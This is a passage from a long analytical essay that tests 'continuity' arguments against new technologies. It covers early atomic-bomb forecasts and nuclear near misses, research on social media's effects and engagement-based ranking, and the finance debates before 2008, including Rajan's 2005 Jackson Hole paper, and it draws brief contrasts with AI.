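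He went much further in Tokyo, where he told reporters, according to Time, that the bomb would have done no more damage to an American city of steel and concrete than ten tons of TNT. That is inconsistent with his own cube-root rule, under which an explosion 1,500 times as powerful as ten tons of TNT should reach about 11 times as far and damage about 130 times the area. The Bombing Survey also found that both explosions flattened brick buildings, which are common in American cities, more than a mile from the centre.

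The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett made a more careful argument in a book published in 1948, the year he won the Nobel Prize. In the central passage, which Torrey quotes in *Letter on Blackett's Book*, he says the Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of bombs on Germany "without decisive result". Blackett took this to equal some 400 improved atomic bombs, and he concluded that a decisive attack on Russia would take thousands because it was far larger than Germany. He was not understating the weapon's power, since his figures equate each atomic bomb with 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs, more than the Survey allowed for either city.

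Volta Torrey, a journalist who helped write the Survey, objected to Blackett's inference from Germany to Russia. Ten plants made 80 percent of Germany's aviation fuel, and the Allies did not attack them until May 1944. The German air force used 195,000 tons of that fuel in May and only 41,000 in November. A country's size is therefore a poor measure of how many targets an attacker must hit. Torrey wrote that an elephant needs a bigger bullet than a mouse but has only one heart. Blackett had used a badly aimed campaign to predict the results of a future one.

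Blackett's conclusion was still reasonable for the arsenal of the day. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but did not expect that loss alone to bring surrender.

The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948) explained that Blackett was using his military argument to defend the Soviet position in the United Nations talks on atomic energy. He reasoned that if atomic bombs were not an altogether different order of weapon, they did not need a drastically new political treatment.

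### What the comparison left out

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) gave the best answer at the time. Some Air Force officers had been telling the press that two days of routine bombing could have destroyed Hiroshima. "Undoubtedly so," replied Bernard Brodie, the Yale naval theorist who wrote the book's military chapters, but the 500 or more bombers needed to do that could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time if they carried atomic bombs.

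When professors at the University of Chicago made the same point against de Seversky, he answered that they were assuming 200 flimsy cities and an enemy with no air force left. He thought an attacker might have to send 150 atomic bombs towards New York to land ten or fifteen. So the two sides agreed fairly closely about what one bomb did to one city, but disagreed about how many bombs a defence could stop.

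Air defence in the Second World War worked by attrition. Brodie estimated that a bombing campaign was worthwhile only if about 90 percent of the aircraft returned from each raid. At 10 percent losses, a force of 220 bombers is down to 77 after ten raids, so defenders who stop one aircraft in ten can eventually win. But if each of the 220 bombers carried an atomic bomb to a separate city, defenders who stopped nine in ten on the first day would still lose 22 cities. No air force had come near that rate of interception. The atomic bomb's greater power was a difference of degree, but it was large enough that attrition could no longer protect cities, much as a small change in one number can determine whether a chain reaction dies out or runs away.

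Brodie's example was London's best day against the V-1, the German flying bomb. On 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached. If the other four had been atomic bombs, he wrote, the survivors would not have considered the record good.

Brodie used this against a popular argument from history. In October 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz told an audience in Washington that people had always been able to devise a defence against any weapon. President Truman told Congress much the same. Brodie replied that people had got used to calling a defence satisfactory when it only reduced the damage. Nimitz's rule had held only because cities and fleets could absorb the attacks that got through, and they could not absorb an atomic bomb.

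De Seversky also argued that an atomic bomb cost millions of dollars, so losing one on the way to its target would be ruinous. Brodie cited an estimate by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer that the price would fall to about $1 million, less than the price of two wartime heavy bombers. A country that had 5,000 bombs and needed 500 hits could then lose nine out of ten. The United States had about 50 bombs in 1948 and about 31,000 in 1967. De Seversky and Blackett had described the late 1940s fairly well but wrongly assumed that those conditions would last.

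### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody in this argument properly foresaw the hydrogen bomb. Brodie thought a vastly more powerful weapon conceivable but unlikely, because scarce uranium or plutonium would do more harm in extra bombs than in a bigger one. His reasoning was sound for fission bombs, but a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a second stage, which designers can enlarge without a matching increase in the scarce material. The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952. On 1 March 1954 it exploded a 15-megaton bomb, which released a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. By the cube-root rule, such a weapon would flatten about 400 square miles. Brodie, who gave New York City's area as 365 square miles, had thought it would take ten bombs to put the city out of action.

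De Seversky had predicted that even a hydrogen bomb would be "a finite weapon" and that designers would end up wanting smaller ones. He was partly right, since the total explosive power of the American arsenal peaked around 1960 and later fell. But he had also dismissed radioactivity as the least important cause of death and destruction at Hiroshima, which was a poor guide to later weapons. After the chemist Harrison Brown warned that radioactive particles from hydrogen bombs would drift on the wind and kill, Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* described scientists who worried that the public was exaggerating the danger. Fallout from the 1954 test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles away, a distance at which ordinary bombs had never harmed anybody, and one of the crew died. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954) soon argued that even peacetime tests were a substantial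 threat.

Missiles ended hope of an effective air defence. In an interview with Graham (1945), *After Trip to Ruined Cities De Seversky Claims Power Of Bombs Overemphasized*, de Seversky predicted a "battle of missiles" in which defenders would jam the electronics and send the weapons off course. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. Such missiles steer by instruments that need no radio signal, so defenders have no signal to jam, and they arrive in about half an hour. Brodie had written that the chance of an adequate defence was exceedingly remote, and no country has yet built one that could stop a large attack.

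Brodie also predicted the spread of the weapon well. He expected countries other than Britain and Canada to be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, called the bomb a problem for "our grandchildren", and a vice-president of General Electric said that no other nation had the wealth and industry to make one. Brodie thought this was national vanity. He argued that other countries now knew a bomb was possible, could copy the best of several methods, and could put all their talent into one task, as Japan had done with its excellent torpedoes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than most experts had thought possible (Ptak, 2015).

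After that success, people overestimated how far the bomb would spread. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and "15 or 20" by 1975. In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts Israel, which has never declared its weapons. Half a century later there were nine. But Kennedy had added "unless we are successful", and governments then worked hard to stop the spread, so it is hard to tell whether he was wrong about how many states wanted the bomb or right about what would happen if nobody acted.

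Brodie expected the bomb to change some things about war and politics but not others. The military had existed to win wars, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* quotes him as writing, "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He also thought the bomb might deter attacks on great powers without preventing the crises from which wars usually grow, in a passage reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2012). This is close to what happened. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war. American and Chinese troops did fight in Korea, before China had the bomb, and Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, when both countries had it. There were still crises over Berlin and Cuba, proxy wars and spying.

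The people who were most wrong on this question thought the bomb had made rivalry between states impossible. After 1945, many scientists and writers argued that countries must form a world government or perish. They correctly saw that the weapon was new, but wrongly concluded that it would require a new kind of politics.

### Did the bomb keep the peace?

Political scientists still disagree about how much of this the bomb caused. In "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons" (1988), John Mueller argued that the great powers would probably have avoided another world war without it. They remembered the last one, the two strongest were reasonably content with what they had won, and even a conventional repeat would have been bad enough to deter them. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is more horrible to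 think about, but hardly anyone who enjoys life would try either.

Robert Jervis replied in the same journal and expanded his case in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars, a country winning on the battlefield could protect its people. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the winner can be destroyed as thoroughly as the loser, and within hours. Leaders facing a nuclear arsenal cannot hope for a quick victory with few losses, as leaders could in 1914 or 1939.

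Brodie had already given some evidence against Mueller. He observed in 1946 that people in the 1930s had probably dreaded war more deeply than in any other era. War came anyway, because the prospect of a conventional war did not deter irresponsible dictators and their general staffs, who believed that aggression would succeed with little loss. Mueller could answer that Hitler was an exception and that the Second World War taught a harsher lesson than the First. That may be true, but we can't know how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

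The arms race is harder for Jervis's theory to explain. If each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, extra weapons add very little. Brodie had already argued that if 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck either economy, it hardly matters that one side has 6,000. Yet both superpowers built tens of thousands, and spent heavily on ways to find and destroy each other's. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Jervis blamed much of this on leaders' failure to understand their situation. The theory could then still be good advice, but if the leading states ignored it for forty years, it is doubtful as a prediction of what states will do.

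Keir Lieber and Daryl Press offer a simpler explanation in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They accept that nuclear weapons deter attack better than anything before them. But they argue that leaders could never be sure the stalemate would last, since better sensors and more accurate missiles might one day let an enemy destroy an arsenal in its silos. So states kept competing for weapons, allies and territory, much as they always had. The record on rivalry fits Lieber and Press's argument better than Jervis's. Mueller could still be wrong about war, because a weapon can make states afraid to fight each other without making them stop competing.

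### What can eighty years without nuclear war prove?

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the world would still have had a 45 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one (0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times). At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 92 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. The long peace has not come close to ruling out the higher rate, which implies a better-than-even chance of nuclear war in the next eighty years.

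Near misses give some information that the bare record lacks:

- In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode. An engineer at an American weapons laboratory later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.
- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo before Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped to calm him. Other accounts differ on how close he came.
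- In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. The following June a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings.
- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

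Such a list offers some evidence of luck and some evidence that the safeguards worked. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the warning, so the chance of war that night was much lower than popular versions of the story suggest. But small chances add up over several incidents. If five incidents each carried a hypothetical 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have led to war was 23 percent.

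These incidents also limit what either side can claim in the dispute about the long peace. Mueller and Jervis both explain why leaders would not choose a nuclear war, but fear of the consequences does not stop a chip from failing, and it may make an officer who believes a false warning act sooner. The missiles that made retaliation hard to escape also left people only minutes to find out whether an alarm was real.

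### Which remedies still worked?

The old military remedies failed because they depended on having time to learn from early defeats, and a nuclear attack could destroy a country's cities in a day. Air defence had worn attackers down over many raids. City dwellers had taken shelter and rebuilt. The United States had entered both world wars poorly prepared and had built most of its forces after the fighting started. The replacement, which Brodie called the first and most vital step in American security, was to make sure that enough weapons would survive an attack to strike back. This required new systems, including hardened silos and submarines that could hide for months.

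The diplomatic remedies held up much better, and better than Brodie's colleagues had expected. Frederick Dunn, who wrote the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon*, thought inspection was the only familiar safeguard with any promise, and his main precedent was the international control of narcotics. He believed inspectors would have to be practically infallible, because a state that cheated could dominate all those that had kept their word. Inspectors have checked compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty since it came into force in 1970. The treaty has survived even though they missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 and North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb.

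Dunn was imagining a world in which everyone else had disarmed. In reality, several states kept large arsenals, so a country that secretly built a few bombs could not dictate to the rest. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to want their own bombs. Both reduced the reward for cheating, which made ordinary inspection good enough. The teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 similarly applied old technology and ordinary diplomacy to a new shortage of time.

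Arms Control Wonk (2014) concedes that Brodie got some things wrong but considers nobody more prescient about the nuclear future. His method may explain this. He reasoned separately about eight claims about the atomic bomb, on questions such as whether a defence existed, how much uranium there was and how easily a saboteur could smuggle a bomb, instead of asking whether the bomb was a normal weapon. On sabotage, he sided with the sceptics and thought the danger overrated.

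### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Much of the relative success in controlling nuclear weapons came from physical facts that have no close equivalent in AI. A bomb needs a minimum quantity of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is usable in a bomb, and separating it, or making plutonium in a reactor, takes large plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. The American government published a long technical account of its project within days of Hiroshima, but readers still needed the uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. Someone who copies the file containing a trained AI model needs only computers to run it. The nearest equivalent in AI to these materials is the large stock of advanced chips needed to train a leading model, but those chips also have many ordinary uses.

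A warhead also does nothing until a person decides to use it, so in 1983 Petrov had the chance to doubt the warning on his screen.

And no company sells warheads to the public. Governments were the only customers, so they could restrict the trade without taking a useful product away from anyone. Civilian nuclear technology did have other uses, but it could also help a country build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most of the AI business, unlike the trade in warheads, is civilian.

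## Was social media just another moral panic?

Social media resembles AI more closely than warheads do, because private companies offered it to billions of people before governments had decided whether to restrict it. When parents began to worry about its effect on their children, sceptics responded with a continuity argument. They said that earlier generations had worried in much the same way about novels, radio and comic books, and that hardly anyone is afraid of those now.

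*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), traces the history behind this argument. It begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. In 1941 Preston concluded that more than half of them were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The heaviest consumers were more nervous, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940. The director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than any earlier medium because parents could not lock it out.

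Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People notice that a new technology is taking up children's time, and they link it to a current social problem. Politicians take up the concern and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory from studying the last technology. They first ask whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which uses harm which children. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and everyone moves on to it.

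The comic book scare followed this pattern. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, politicians held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code, but teenage aggression remained a problem. Carol Tilley later went through Wertham's papers and found that he had distorted and fabricated some of his evidence.

This history is a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence of harm, but a much weaker reason to think a technology is safe. Preston's survey could not show whether crime dramas made children nervous or nervous children liked crime dramas. Orben writes that evidence did not calm people's fears in any of these cases, and that they just found something else to worry about. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* offers another reason such fears fade: people who have personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts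 the young. Fear of radio would then have died out as its first listeners became parents, whether or not Preston was right. Orben does not argue that social media is harmless. She complains that research is too slow to guide policymakers.

### What was supposed to be new

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known discontinuity claim about social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that childhood changed between about 2010 and 2015, when teenagers exchanged basic phones for smartphones. Unlike a radio programme, which was the same for every listener and came to an end, a social media feed is endless, and software fills it with items likely to hold that particular user's attention. Much of the feed comes from classmates, with a public count of how many people approved, and teenagers still have their phones with them at bedtime.

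The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She wrote that studies following young people over time suggested that those who already had mental health problems used the platforms more or differently. Part of Haidt's answer is that much of the harm is collective. A girl who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay on it may become lonelier, so comparing her with them would miss the platform's effect on the whole group.

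Haidt and Odgers could both be right: social media could be a new kind of medium and still have a small average effect. Showing that it is new therefore doesn't establish how large its effect is, which needs separate evidence.

### How much does social media affect well-being?

Orben and her Oxford colleague Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering more than 300,000 teenagers and parents in Britain and the United States. They counted over 600 million defensible ways to analyse the data. Depending on the choice, a researcher could find a harm, a benefit or no effect, so they ran a large sample of the analyses. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019), wellbeing had nearly as negative an association with eating potatoes as with technology use, and its association with being bullied was 4.3 times as negative as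 with technology use.

The 0.4 percent is a share of the variation in well-being between teenagers. It is the square of the correlation, so the correlation is about 0.06. A *standard deviation* measures how widely people are spread around the average. A teenager one standard deviation above average in technology use would typically be 0.06 standard deviations below average in well-being, which is still a tiny difference. But the figure covers technology in general, including television, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that it reflects only how long teenagers spent. An hour of homework on a computer in the afternoon counted the same as an hour of scrolling at ten at night.

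Experiments can establish cause and effect. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The main sample had 1,661 people. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also became less politically polarised but knew less about the news. Researchers ran much larger trials before the 2020 election and found smaller gains in users' emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations for leaving Facebook and 0.04 for leaving Instagram.

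Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, instead used the gradual spread of Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. They combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health, then compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same months at colleges that had not. Poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations more at the colleges that had just got Facebook, about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job.

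This method works only if the two groups of colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that they would have. The first group consisted of elite universities such as Harvard, while the last included many community colleges. Students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by about as much as Facebook's supposed effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving it out could bias the estimate downwards, since those students had used Facebook for longest and may have been more vulnerable. Their study is among the best on the subject, but basing a policy on it alone would be rash.

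It also doesn't fit well with Haidt's account. Facebook had no content feed in those years, and few students could have used it on a phone. If it did make them unhappier, engagement ranking and constant access were not the cause. Braghieri and colleagues think the cause was social comparison, partly because the effects were larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so had more reason to feel left out of parties.

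### Why can a small average hide a large harm?

An average gain of 0.09 standard deviations from leaving Facebook could mean that everybody gained 0.09. It could also mean that 9 percent of people gained a full standard deviation, which would noticeably change their lives, and the rest gained nothing.

Braghieri and colleagues found larger effects among students whose traits, such as sex and age, predicted the highest risk of mental illness. Depression diagnoses and antidepressant use also rose in that group. Across all students, they estimate that the effect was equivalent to a two-percentage-point rise in the share suffering from depression, from 25 percent. That would be 20,000 more depressed students per million, even though the average student would hardly have noticed a difference.

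But the average effect may be small because the effect is small for nearly everyone, and a small average could hide large benefits to some people just as easily as serious harm to others. Anyone who claims that it hides serious harm has to show who is being harmed.

Experiments on individuals can miss harms that affect a whole group. Suppose Facebook leads the students at one college to meet in person less often, and this makes all of them 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, including those who never use it. An experiment that pays half the students to quit won't detect this harm, because both halves still live at the same college. Those who quit may even look worse off, since their friends still make plans on Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues compared whole colleges, so their estimate includes such effects. It is about the same size as the estimate from Allcott's experiment, which gives no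 sign that the collective harm is much larger. The comparison is rough, though, because the two teams used different measures and studied Facebook more than a decade apart.

### How does ranking by engagement go wrong?

A platform would like to show people what they value, but it cannot observe that directly. Its engineers instead train a model to predict the clicks, replies and time spent that it can observe, and rank posts by those predictions. This is an example of the general problem with optimising a stand-in for what one wants.

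Twitter, now called X, published part of its formula for ranking posts in the spring of 2023. The software estimated the probability that a user would take each of ten actions, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. In an invented example, a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a pleasant photograph and a 0.2 percent chance of replying to it. Those two terms add up to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5, or about 0.08. An insulting political post with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply gets about 0.42, so it ranks far above the photograph. This happens without any rule favoring insults, because the formula gave angry and friendly replies the same weight. It did have large penalties for posts that users were likely to report, but most people who argue with a post don't report it.

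*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets without being told which was which. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

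Users liked the tweets ranked by engagement slightly better overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones. So engagement predicted what people wanted tolerably well in general but badly for politics. Ranking tweets by what people say they want has side effects too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets this way, the selection became less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. They saw about as much hostility towards the other side as before.

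Seeing angrier posts for a few minutes doesn't necessarily change people's politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed for three months. The samples included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* (2023) that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

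These experiments tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off, though many people took the results as evidence that it was politically harmless. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested turning X's algorithm on as well as off, with 4,965 American users over about seven weeks in 2023. Turning it off had no effect on political attitudes. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither change affected users' well-being or their hostility to the other party.

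Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was turned off. This is plausible, but the two groups were also different kinds of people, since only 24 percent of users started on the chronological feed.

Other researchers have left the ranking on and changed what it favours. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to re-sort the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts down made users about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and adding such posts made them about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with three years or more of the recent American trend in these feelings. The comparison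 looks large partly because the trend is less than one degree a year.

The effect seems to last, but it is small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between users' warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees, and lowered a broader index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no effect on well-being. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day and time on Facebook fell by about as much, so a company might be able to make its feed less divisive without losing much business.

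All these experiments changed what participants saw, but politicians and journalists kept writing for the ordinary algorithm. If a whole platform stopped rewarding insults, people might write fewer of them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested part of this feedback between ranking and behaviour in a controlled experiment, and found that personalised rankings that reward engagement made audiences more polarised and increased the consumption of extreme content. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on an entire real platform.

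### What have courts and governments decided?

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded $6 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that campaigners were already celebrating a New Mexico verdict from the day before. In June the judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The companies then appealed, as NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July.

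The jurors had to decide whether the companies' conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in harming one person, whereas researchers estimate effects across thousands of people. A platform with almost no average effect can still have injured this plaintiff, and her injury does not show how many others were harmed. If the companies win their appeal on a point of law, the ruling will not show that their products are safe.

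American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers challenged the design of the products, including features that keep people scrolling. None of the experiments described above isolated those features. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) warned people who dislike Meta, as Techdirt's own writers do, to consider what else they were supporting when they cheered the verdicts.

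Governments have moved quickly in the past year to restrict children's use of social media. Australia banned it for children under 16 in December 2025. By July 2026, more than 20 countries had introduced or proposed restrictions, with five in force, according to an AFP count (*Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*, Hürriyet Daily News). Brazil requires platforms to check ages and link the accounts of under-16s to their parents' accounts. In June, the United Arab Emirates set a minimum age of 15 (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*), and Britain announced a ban for under-16s (Husain, 2026, *The UK has just banned social media for under-16s*). But Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, found that governments generally prefer requiring platforms to design safer products to adopting full bans.

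Almost none of the experimental evidence is about the people these laws cover. Allcott's participants and those in the feed experiments were adults, and Braghieri and colleagues studied college students. A government may still reasonably act before the evidence is in, as governments often do to protect children. Because countries are introducing limits at different times, researchers may be able to compare them much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

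### Which parts of the continuity argument held up?

The motives behind social media were old. Companies wanted advertising revenue, and teenagers have always compared themselves with one another. The new part was ranking each person's feed using predictions of their behaviour. There is good evidence that this ranking promotes hostile political posts, but much less that it is what makes teenagers depressed.

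The sceptics were closer to the truth about the size of the effect on the average user than people who spoke of a rewired generation. But a small average effect could still add up to substantial harm if it is real and nearly everybody is exposed. Under what they call relatively strong assumptions, Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among American college students over two decades, though Eckles's doubts apply to that figure too.

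Radio also spread through a whole country in less than twenty years, but a radio set stayed much the same after a family bought it. A social media platform can change its ranking for all its users overnight. In 2022, Braghieri and colleagues published a study of Facebook's first two and a half years, but by then teenagers were watching short videos chosen by an algorithm. Orben's complaint that research restarts with each new technology also applies when a single company changes its product.

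Governments are now applying familiar remedies to social media, including lawsuits, age limits and product safety rules, but these came very late. A 1998 American law already required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, but many sites just asked for a date of birth, and children lied. Lessig had described this problem of a seller who cannot see the customer. Solving it now means checking adults' ages too, and Orben warned in 2020 that age checks for pornography sites would create databases of very sensitive information. She cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are apparent, controlling it has become "very difficult, expensive and slow".

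Facebook opened to the public in September 2006. Someone who joined that month at 13 had turned 32 by December 2025, when Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect.

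## Were new financial products and trading machines just faster finance?

We can check arguments from the past against a much longer record in finance than in social media. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff collected eight centuries of defaults, currency collapses and bank failures from 66 countries. They found that before one crisis after another, investors and officials had wrongly persuaded themselves that the old rules no longer applied, because they had learned from past mistakes or had better methods.

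Reinhart and Rogoff calculate that American house prices, adjusted for inflation, rose 27 percent between 1890 and 1996, then 92 percent in the next ten years. Earlier crises were a fairly good guide to what followed. Unemployment had risen by an average of 7 percentage points after severe banking crises, and in the United States it went from 4.4 percent in 2007 to 10 percent in 2009. But Reinhart and Rogoff started from crises, so they cannot tell us how often people who thought times had changed were right.

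Other people went wrong before 2008 by trusting the past. In July 2005 an interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, then President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, about the danger of a nationwide fall in house prices. Bernanke thought it unlikely and said, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis." He was making an inductive continuity argument, and he overlooked the fall in house prices during the Depression. Bankers reasoned similarly about new mortgage securities. The risk that a borrower might not repay was very old, and the new securities seemed to spread it more safely. One person could easily make both mistakes, believing that finance had changed enough to make heavy borrowing safe but that house prices would behave as they always had.

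### The argument at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) to central bankers and economists at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The conference honoured Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Rajan accepted that new financial products had made people much better off on the whole, but he worried about the people who managed the money. A bank manager in the 1950s earned a mostly fixed salary and faced ruin if depositors panicked, so had little to gain from gambling. An investment manager in 2005 earned more and attracted new clients when returns were high, but lost much less when returns were poor.

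Such managers could profit from *tail risks*, which pay a little in most years and cost a great deal in a rare bad one. As an invented example, suppose a manager guarantees $200 million of bonds for $3 million a year, and the bonds have a 2 percent chance of becoming worthless each year. The expected cost is $4 million a year, so the business loses money on average. But the manager has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and can collect a bonus in each of those years. Rajan noted that insurers and pension funds had started selling guarantees against default.

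An investment with a small chance of a large loss can look excellent on its record until that loss occurs. Between 1990 and 1997, the average monthly loss among hedge funds that followed one common bond-trading strategy never exceeded 2.58 percent. They lost 6.45 percent in September 1998, after Russia defaulted, and another 6.09 percent in October.

Rajan also thought managers had good reason to copy one another, because clients tend to forgive losses that other managers made too. He thought low interest rates would push many managers towards riskier investments at the same time.

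Banks, meanwhile, seemed to be getting rid of risk by selling their loans. In the typical deal Rajan describes, a bank pooled many loans and divided the losses among investors in a fixed order. One group took losses up to the first 3 percent of the pool, and a second group took the next 4 percent. The senior investors lost nothing unless losses passed 7 percent.

How safe the senior investors are depends on whether loans default separately or together. Suppose a pool has 100 equal loans, each with a 2 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than seven is about 1 in 1,100. If the loans all default together or not at all, there is a 1 in 50 chance that they all default and the senior investors lose everything. The expected loss on the pool is 2 percent in both cases, so examining the loans one at a time would not reveal the difference.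 Rajan cited evidence from 1998 that correlations near zero in ordinary times can jump to one overnight. He also observed that American banks' earnings had not become steadier, although one would expect them to if the banks were really shedding risk.

The audience was mostly unconvinced. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", the belief that private interest and technological change will make people better off if the economy is stable. He thought that spreading risk had made financial institutions sturdier.

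Lawrence Summers, then president of Harvard and a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided" and compared finance with transport. As people moved from stagecoaches to trains and aeroplanes, they came to depend on a few hubs and the worst accidents became much bigger, but hardly anyone would want to go back. Summers granted that Rajan was right to warn about feedback in financial markets, but he feared that the paper would encourage governments to adopt bad restrictions.

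Summers's comparison with transport allows for rare disasters, which makes it better than a simple appeal to progress. But bank failures spread in a way that plane crashes do not. When a large bank fails, lenders become wary of similar banks, and forced sales lower the value of what those banks own. Air travel also became safe with the help of pilot licences, air traffic control and public investigations of crashes, so the comparison supports regulating finance at least as much as leaving it alone.

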